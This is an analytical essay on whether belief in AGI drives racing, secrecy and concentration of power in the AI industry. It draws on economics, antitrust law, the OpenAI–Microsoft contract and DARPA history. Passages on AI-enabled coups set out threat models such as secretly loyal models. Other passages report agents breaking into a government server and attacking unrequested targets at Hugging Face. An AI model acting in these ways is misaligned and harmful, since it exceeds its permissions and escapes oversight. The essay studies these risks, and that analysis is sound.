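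Better methods also make it cheaper to catch up. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $600 million today would cost $100 million next year and about $17 million the year after. Brennan and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1, which matched leading American models in early 2025 without comparable resources. But the leaders can use the same methods on far more chips. When DeepSeek's success alarmed investors, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that cheaper AI would lead to "exponentially more demand". Much of that demand would go to companies like Microsoft.

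Customers have benefited from falling prices. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. More recently, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. This growth does not guarantee lower prices, because demand may grow faster than supply. A company can also cut the price of last year's model while charging a great deal for its newest one.

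Open-weight models probably do most to limit what closed developers can charge. Any company with enough chips can download one and sell access to it, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A closed developer can charge extra only for whatever its model does better. If open models are six months behind, customers can get something similar to each new closed model for much less after roughly six months. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This result is alarming for security, but it also shows that customers who leave the closed developers no longer have to settle for a weak model.

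This check on market power could disappear, since the companies that release open models can stop whenever they choose. Open models also need chips to run, so they do less to reduce the power of the companies that make chips or own data centres. Nvidia has been arguing for American open-weight models, which fits its interests because it sells chips whichever model people use. The case that AI has become concentrated is therefore much stronger for compute than for models.

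### Influence over governments

Companies with this much money can spend some of it on politics. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Both sides of the debate now get part of their funding from the AI industry.

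The industry does not always get the policies it wants. Much of it supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Governments also depend on AI companies as suppliers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, records a recurring concern that a few corporations and countries control most of the compute, talent and data for frontier AI, and that governments often have less power than people think. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for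 fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department. Anthropic could not impose its terms because the government had other suppliers. The government would have been in a much weaker position if only one company had been able to do the work.

The promise of highly capable AI attracted public money long before anyone used the term AGI. Brennan and colleagues write that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme did not meet its own goals. Governments can therefore give AI developers money and attention for promises the developers never keep, though in this case the support did not last.

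### Too big to fail

Brennan and colleagues argue that AI firms want to become "too big to fail". A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels obliged to rescue it. Such a company can take large risks knowing that taxpayers will bear part of the loss, and lenders will charge it lower interest than they charge smaller rivals.

In 2025, seven technology companies that had gained from the AI boom made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Brennan and colleagues argue that a collapse in AI shares would therefore hurt millions of people who never chose to invest in AI, including anyone whose pension follows the index. They add that the government has already tied itself to the industry's success. The Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for data centres, and in April 2025 Trump cited the industry's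 demand for electricity in an order to expand coal mining. Brennan and colleagues compare this support to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, but consider AI more speculative and its value to the public unproven.

Some of their case is out of date. They wrote in June 2025 that AI had no profitable uses, even on the horizon, but millions of people and businesses have since begun paying for it. OpenAI still loses money, but growing demand makes a collapse less likely. It also means that a collapse would hurt more of the economy.

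The US government has said it would not rescue an AI company. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. This argument is good if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but much weaker if they all fail together, which could happen because they have similar lenders and suppliers and have made investors similar promises. Governments can also change their minds in a crisis. In September 2008 the United States let the bank Lehman Brothers collapse, then rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

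### Altman's warning about safety

Sam Altman worries that concern about safety could concentrate power. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say. He also worried that AI might escape human control, but he thought that people frightened enough of this might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so bring about the concentration he feared. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled criticism of Dario Amodei, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly.

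Altman has a commercial interest in weaker regulation, and OpenAI is one of the few companies he might have been warning about. OpenAI has released two open-weight models but keeps its most powerful ones closed. Still, his argument does not depend on his motives. A rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow would protect them from competition, and an official with the power to stop dangerous AI projects could also stop political opponents' projects. Whether regulation has these effects depends on what the rules require. Requiring large developers to report accidents, for example, would not obviously give anyone control of AI.

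Altman also expects AI to spread power by helping more people than ever to start small businesses, though he admitted that this would take longer than he had thought. These businesses would gain customers and independence, but each would need an AI supplier. They would be safest if they could switch suppliers.

### How a handful of people could take control

Nobody comes close to controlling the world today. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, no company earns even 1% of world GDP. OpenAI's annualised revenue is less than 0.05%. To go from market power to control of the future, a small group would need a kind of power that money has not bought before.

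AI might supply it by replacing people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, and failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to an institution's leaders instead of the law. A president with an army of obedient machines would not have to persuade soldiers to follow an illegal order.
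- AI systems could have secret loyalties. Someone at a developer might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers, including the army.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan a coup or design weapons while nobody else had AI good enough to stop them.

Exclusive access would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly because, as Cotra explains, the same lead in time would then become a much larger lead in capability. Suppose one company is three months ahead and capability, by some measure, doubles every four months. Its systems are about 1.7 times as capable as its rivals'. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would make them about 90 times as capable. The police and army might then depend on that company's AI to protect the country, including from the company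 itself.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a world government without intending to. Whoever runs the project has to decide whom its AI should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board could still choose to share its power, for example by giving away the model weights, but nobody could force it to.

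According to Forethought, whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid progress lasts, and whether the project can do without outside suppliers. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spread gradually through the economy, as Industrial Revolution technology did, other countries could probably keep up. The need for chips is another obstacle, because several countries make essential parts of chipmaking equipment and could refuse to supply a project that threatened them.

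### The Forethought estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, which ran in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future (nonplus, 2026, LessWrong version). The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. The alignment assumption matters because people can't use AI to control everyone else if the AI is outside their control.

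The overall probability is lower for anyone who doubts the assumptions. Someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 60% chance of being solved if it does, would put this danger at about 10%. They would then have to add the chance that a small group takes control in some other way.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. China's small share of the world's compute makes this look unlikely now, but an autocracy already has few people in charge, so less has to change after it gets ahead. In the other route, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company, combining legal authority and command of the army with the company's technology. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%.

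The company routes are less likely because a company's own government could see that it was becoming too powerful and step in, by force if necessary. Forethought's earlier note makes the same argument and adds that no such authority stands above a government that runs its own AGI project. Other countries could threaten that government with war or cut off its supplies, but courts and legislatures at home would face a leader who already commanded the security forces. Governments are therefore both the main protection against a company that tries to seize power and the institutions most able to seize it themselves. That protection disappears if a president and a company work together to seize power.

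Even so, Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, it would be better for a government to run it than a company, though it leaves open whether other considerations outweigh this one. Democratic governments have more legitimacy, and nobody designed company boards to control political power. A chief executive with superintelligence might mislead the board or ignore it. Cotra worries more about companies than nonplus does, but one of her readers replied that governments were much more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies than to be overpowered by them.

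The 8% depends on governments noticing in time. A government could easily defeat an AI company today, but only if it knew it needed to. Secrecy around unreleased models makes that less certain, because even outside experts cannot tell how fast a company's internal systems are improving. Keeping several companies at the same level would also offer protection, because each could use its AI to defend against the others. But Cotra points out that close competition leaves less time for safety work, and some formal models also imply that fewer firms may be safer.

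nonplus is open about how uncertain the estimates are. The ranges are wide, and the numbers combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it does not turn guesses into measurements. Suppose that a route has three steps and someone gives each a 40% chance. The whole route then has a probability of about 6%. At 60% for each step, it has a probability of about 22%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore disagree more than threefold about the result. The claim that governments pose more danger than companies is probably more reliable than the 23%, because it rests on the fact that governments already have armies.

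### Losing power without a coup

A few people could also gain control without seizing it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a broader definition than nonplus, covering any case in which AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in a way that keeps reinforcing itself. The group could be larger than 25 people, and its power could be economic or come from control over what people believe.

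Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups, described such a future on an 80,000 Hours podcast. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers people the most generous benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, but a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else hears and believes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how power might become concentrated without anyone planning it. Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour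 of replacing more people, which would increase their profits further. A firm or country that refused to replace people with AI would fall behind those that replaced them.

Governments that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive this loss of dependence. However, Norway still needs its people to work, and AI could remove that need too. This kind of concentration could happen without superintelligence or a coup, but only if AI can replace most workers, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

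## Would the effects occur if AGI never arrived?

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets and compete hard. When Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010, Boeing put aside its ideas for a new aircraft and took the quicker option of fitting larger engines to the 737. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. That software contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about the software.

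Firms in an expensive industry, such as Boeing, can hurry, hide things and dominate their market for ordinary commercial reasons. On the deflationary view, AI developers are doing much the same.

### High fixed costs

High fixed costs, which a firm must pay before it sells anything, limit how many firms can survive. Suppose customers pay AI developers $120 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $30 billion a year on research and training to keep up. If the developers share the market equally, it can support four of them. If keeping up costs $60 billion, it can support only two. Each developer has a reason to hurry, because a late product recovers less of what the developer has already spent. Each also has a reason to guard its methods, because a rival that copied them would avoid part of the cost.

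This explanation does not require anyone to believe in AGI, but belief could change how many developers survive. If investors expected $300 billion a year in future, they might keep ten developers going at a loss. Belief in AGI would then make the market less concentrated while it lasted, and the weaker firms would fail when it ended.

Ordinary competition also gives a country little reason to race. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed much the same, and every developed country now has electricity. Someone who thinks AI is only as important as electricity therefore has little reason to fear that China will develop it first. Companies have more reason to fear losing, because a firm that comes second may go bankrupt, while a country can adopt a rival's invention.

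### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They separate inventing new AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, so they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They also expect it to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies caused in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

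The atomic bomb was a milestone because an explosion proved at once that its builders had succeeded, and the bomb soon changed the world. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter in May 2025, argues that AGI has neither property. Whether a system outperforms people at most paid work depends partly on what people let it do. A system could have more medical knowledge than any researcher and still be unable to do the job, because society would not allow it to run large experiments on patients.

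Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, so secrets leak and rivals catch up. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and thought it mattered more which country used AI better. They distinguish capability, which is a property of the system, from power, which depends on the permissions and tools that people give the system. Businesses and governments therefore could not use a company's announcement of AGI to decide what to do next.

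If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, racing to AGI is a mistake, but people could still do it. They accept that company leaders have "enormous incentives" to declare some future system to be AGI, and that share values may rest partly on the promise of AGI. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that researchers work too much on replacing human labour and too little on helping people do their jobs. They attribute this partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. So even leading proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology think that the vision of AGI has some influence of its own.

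### Their replies to the progress of 2026

Later events have weakened parts of the case Kapoor and Narayanan made in 2025. They wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, and that OpenAI's best model could not operate independently in the real world. A year later, an OpenAI agent found its own way into an Australian government server. They also expected business incentives to discourage companies from deploying AI without enough oversight. Those incentives did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, though OpenAI tightened its practices afterward.

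The central claim, that society changes more slowly than AI does, has held up better. Even the journalist Derek Thompson, who asks whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts it for jobs. US growth was average and unemployment was below 5% when he wrote. He is more worried about danger, because AI can develop risky abilities that its makers did not foresee, and he thinks this could justify government keeping some models off the market. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers, unlike businesses, can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to change. But they reply that others will match a restricted model within a few months. That makes it less likely that one company will dominate everyone else, but it also means that many groups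 will soon have the same dangerous hacking capability.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where progress has been rapid, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this distinction, because a computer can check a proof.

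Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal view holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September he explained why he did not think such a break was close, even though Anthropic was publishing figures on how much of its work AI did. At many software companies AI already writes nearly all the code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. People do the parts of the job that are hard to specify, which also keeps them in control. If AI could build its successors without human involvement, that control could break down.

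This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Narayanan still denies that AGI is a threshold, but he accepts that fully automated AI research might be one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that human work slows research less than it did, but it does not show that AI can do the research without humans.

### The prize that competitors believe in

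Competitors respond to the prize they believe in, whether or not it exists. In the simple model of two racing firms used earlier, each puts 20% of its effort into speed instead of safety if it would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from a safe win. If the loss from disaster stays the same, that share rises to 25% when both believe the prize is twice as large, and to 31% when they believe it is ten times as large.

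The danger, by contrast, depends on what the technology can actually do. If it could not cause a catastrophe, the firms would waste money and perhaps release bad products, but no amount of speed would lead to disaster. It would be worse if the firms underestimated a technology that was dangerous. In the model, two firms that thought the prize was worth only half as much as they stood to lose would still put 14% of their effort into speed. That would create a 14% chance of disaster, even though neither firm expected anything remarkable.

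The prize in a race need not be AGI. Lawfare reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI a race in which "speed wins" when he ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems. His argument would apply to any weapon that gives an advantage to whoever gets it first.

### Which came first

Racing and secrecy both appeared on a small scale before capable AI did. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly to counter Google's DeepMind, when no AI could write a coherent page. Within weeks, Sutskever was planning to share less as AI got closer. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by today's standards, for fear that people would misuse it. Expectations about future AI explain these decisions much better than the technology of the time does.

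Concentration has a cause older than the pursuit of AGI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominated cloud computing before ChatGPT appeared, because they had built data centres for shops, offices and search engines. They could rent or give computing power to AI developers whether or not anyone believed in AGI.

All three effects then grew enormously after 2022, when AI became useful enough to sell. Events in 2025 offer a test of how much they still depended on belief in AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, many users found it less impressive than they had expected, and talk of imminent AGI briefly cooled. In October, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all raised their spending plans anyway. If belief in AGI had been the main reason for the spending, the spending should have slowed. The test is weak, because these companies plan years ahead and their leaders may not have shared the public's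 doubts.

### Developers with and without the goal

Another way to isolate the effect of belief in AGI is to compare developers that pursue it with similar firms that do not. Microsoft is a useful comparison for racing because its contract with OpenAI reportedly barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until October 2025. It still hurried to add a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google rushed out an advertisement for its own chatbot that contained a factual error. The two companies were competing for the search market, although the model in Bing came from OpenAI, which was pursuing AGI.

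Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect it from commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors had valued it at about $32 billion, although it had no product and had published almost nothing about its methods. So a company that promises superintelligence can attract investment and keep its methods secret even if it sells nothing.

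Companies pursuing AGI are not consistently more secretive than others, though. Midjourney scores as badly for transparency as xAI does, while DeepSeek gives its models away. These are individual companies chosen for contrast, and they differ in size, customers and country as well as goals. They show that commercial motives alone can lead a company to rush or keep secrets, and that belief in AGI alone probably can too. They don't show how much each contributes at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which has both.

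### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows most clearly how the idea of AGI could affect companies before AGI existed. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI later explained that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover what came afterwards. This was meant to stop an investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for humanity's benefit, but it also let OpenAI's board decide when Microsoft would lose access to new technology.

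The software developer and blogger Simon Willison points out that the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract like this. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used the $100 billion profit test instead. That sum was roughly the maximum owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement* concluded that Microsoft might keep its access for a decade or more. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that, according to one source, Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030 in any case.

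The reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed, though over forecast sales rather than intelligence. They changed the terms twice more.

| Version | Who or what settled whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Whether Microsoft's licence covered a new system |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | When Microsoft's access would end |
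| October 2025 | A panel of independent experts, if OpenAI declared AGI | How long OpenAI shared revenue, and Microsoft's access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they counted as AGI. The latest terms, announced by OpenAI (2026), keep that date but make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone.

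While it lasted, the clause gave OpenAI a threat to use in negotiations and gave Microsoft a reason to insist on a definition of AGI that OpenAI would struggle to meet. It also reportedly kept Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, from competing to build AGI. Within weeks of being released from that restriction, Microsoft announced a team to work on superintelligence. The clause may have encouraged secrecy as well. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not published a paper on levels of AI capability. Some of Wired's sources linked this to the Microsoft talks, because the paper might have made AGI harder to declare. OpenAI denied holding it back for that reason.

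A declaration of AGI could still have affected Microsoft's rights in May 2025, when Kapoor and Narayanan claimed that one would have no implications for businesses. Their claim was true of this contract by September 2026, when Brockman said "I think we're there." He could call AGI a "spiritual concept" without either company losing anything.

The clause began with a belief about AGI, but the companies soon put commercial interests first. They defined AGI as a sum of money owed to investors, then removed the clause because they wanted, in OpenAI's word, "predictability".

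### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The US government had already funded work on a similar promise in the 1980s. In 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, set out to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that DARPA spent just over $1 billion on this in ten years. Anthropic now spends about as much on compute every ten days, ignoring inflation.

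DARPA imagined the programme as a pyramid whose layers all had to work together. Better chips would make faster computers possible, and the computers would run AI software that could drive an army vehicle, assist fighter pilots and help manage naval battles. The computers became much faster, but engineers could build a rule-based expert system for a particular job but not one that worked across many. Many tasks were also hard to divide among the new machines' thousands of processors.

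Strategic Computing also had a rival in Japan, which had announced a "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers. Many in Congress found this more alarming than the Soviet Union, and American researchers used it to win more funding. But the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade, though other programmes and private companies deserve much of the credit. Some of the programme's supporters thought Japan had been on the wrong track from the start. As with the missile gap, fear of a rival raised money even though the rival was not ahead.

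Power became somewhat more concentrated, but not for long. By 1993 two companies that DARPA had supported, Thinking Machines and Intel, had about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers, which have very large numbers of processors. Critics blamed DARPA's favouritism, and government auditors found that DARPA had not taken part in any major purchase of new machines from the two companies' rivals. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. It had depended heavily on the state. *Computer technology*, a 2003 review by John Alic in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90% of the company's massively parallel computers had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors.

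There is less sign of secrecy. DARPA published its plan and worked with many universities. It hired Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history, then withdrew the funding. Its computing office had worried that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one. But Roland and Shiman rarely thought anyone was trying to hide anything. Their experience suggests a public agency's ordinary caution more than the secrecy of a race to build a weapon.

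The programme left behind several useful things:

- One of its speech systems recognised a thousand words with 94% accuracy by 1989.
- At least 150 sites used an operating system it had supported, called Mach.
- Universities got new computers, and DARPA kept up a service that manufactured chips to their researchers' own designs.

The AI Now Institute says that everyone now acknowledges that the programme failed. Alic thought it misleading to call it a failure, because such a mixed programme has no single measure of success and its benefits might take decades to appear. He admitted in 2003 that it had produced few civilian benefits so far. They disagree partly because they use different standards, since DARPA clearly failed to build a thinking machine but did improve computing. Even so, the parallel processors that train today's AI descend mainly from graphics chips for video games, an ordinary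 commercial product.

Government funding for advanced computing continued after hopes for machine intelligence faded. DARPA's managers turned to computing speed instead and helped to shape a wider federal programme in high-performance computing. For 1992 the White House requested $638 million for that work across several agencies, $149 million more than the year before. The increase alone was larger than Strategic Computing's average annual budget. The new programme had other supporters and would probably have existed anyway, but it gave DARPA's computer researchers new work after the original promise failed.

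### What would remain after a disappointment

A disappointment today would leave much more behind. If AI stopped improving next year and investors gave up on AGI, the data centres and their power supplies would remain, though the chips would lose much of their value within a few years. Borrowers would still owe the money they had spent on this infrastructure. OpenAI and Microsoft would still have their agreement, and laws on safety reporting or on what states may regulate would stay in force until changed.

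The race to build larger models would probably slow, because fewer investors would pay for it. Companies would still guard the methods behind products that sold. Ownership might become more concentrated if the large cloud companies bought failed developers' data centres. Something similar happened in telecommunications, where companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than their customers needed. Many of these companies went bankrupt, and stronger ones bought their cables cheaply.

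The belief could also return. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that people can revive the hype around a technology after it has disappointed them. AI's history supports this, since DARPA began Strategic Computing after the field had already lost funding once, in the 1970s.

### How much each cause explains

| Effect | Belief in AGI | Actual capability | Ordinary commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intense competition | Explains why investors fund firms with no product and governments fear losing. Good evidence of influence, little on its size | Explains why a strong release forces rivals to respond, and why hurrying could be dangerous. Good evidence for present harms, none yet for a catastrophe | Explains rushed products and the cost of delay. Strong evidence, including from other industries |
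| More secrecy | Explains early plans to publish less, and perhaps caution about AI's role in research. Moderate evidence from very few companies | Explains limits on hacking models and protection of weights. Strong evidence | Explains hidden methods and training data. Strong evidence |
| More concentrated power | Explains some investment and political support, but may also keep more competitors alive. Weak to moderate evidence | Explains dependence on the best models. Moderate evidence for markets, mostly theory for control of the future | Explains the dominance of firms with compute and cash. Strong evidence |

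Most of what has happened so far could therefore have happened without the belief in AGI, though probably more slowly and with less money. The belief matters most when a company has little to sell, as with OpenAI in 2016 or Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It matters less once a company has millions of customers, because ordinary commerce then gives it many of the same incentives.

The gains of 2026 make it harder to treat AGI as an empty promise. Depending on the definition, AGI may already have arrived or may never arrive, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous either way. The gains also make it harder to tell whether the effects come from belief in AGI or from commercial interest, since a company whose models improve this quickly has more reason to believe in AGI and more to sell. For safety, whether a system counts as AGI now matters less than whether AI can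 carry out AI research without people.

They also make the ordinary-competition view less reassuring than it seems. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX for commercial reasons, and regulators could ground it after two crashes. An AI developer might hurry for the same reasons and release the weights of a model that could help anyone attack a power grid, and regulators could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it.

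## Remedies that reduce one effect and worsen another

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so most proposed remedies would apply earlier, while companies are still building and testing it. Few of them help with racing, secrecy and concentrated power at once. For example, developers that agree to slow down may race less, but they also become a small group of rivals making decisions together.

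### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei (2026) made the best-known proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September. He wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack in the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argued that studying today's models for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

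Companies would keep training models under his plan, but more slowly. It has three steps:

- Each company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step straight away.
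- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing. Amodei would keep export controls on chips in the meantime.

Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) names Hassabis as another supporter.

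In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the most concrete. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The gap makes sense if Anthropic fears losing ground to rivals that do not wait.

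A waiting period is easy to write into law but hard to check, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when its own researchers start using it. Checking therefore depends on the embedded evaluators, who could confirm that a company had waited without telling its rivals how good the model was. The formal models of racing support this kind of selective openness.

Amodei's plan for coordinated pacing does little about concentrated power. He writes that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". If everyone slows down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar objection about countries. It argues that rules rich democracies write for everyone else are unlikely to win the cooperation they need, and that a danger as large as the one Amodei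 describes would also affect countries outside the coalition.

### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers much as an agreement to raise prices does. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of a years-long agreement not to compete over pollution controls, which would have left the air dirtier for longer. The carmakers settled without admitting to such an agreement and promised not to make one in future.

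AI companies would answer that their agreement protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court said that anyone who thought competition too dangerous for an industry should take the argument to Congress.

In antitrust cases, courts condemn price-fixing without asking whether it did any good, but they judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the benefits are clear. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission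 could publish guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, without waiting for a new law. A joint pause is harder to defend than joint research, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent one.

The companies' discussion of Amodei's plan soon led to a lawsuit, Buist v. Anthropic, which Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, but they do not say that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages.

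The consumers' evidence consists of public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei proposed coordination and wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In the consumers' words, the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. No ruling had been reported by early December. The consumers would presumably have to show that the companies had agreed on a slower pace, not just that they had talked about safety and shared an opinion.

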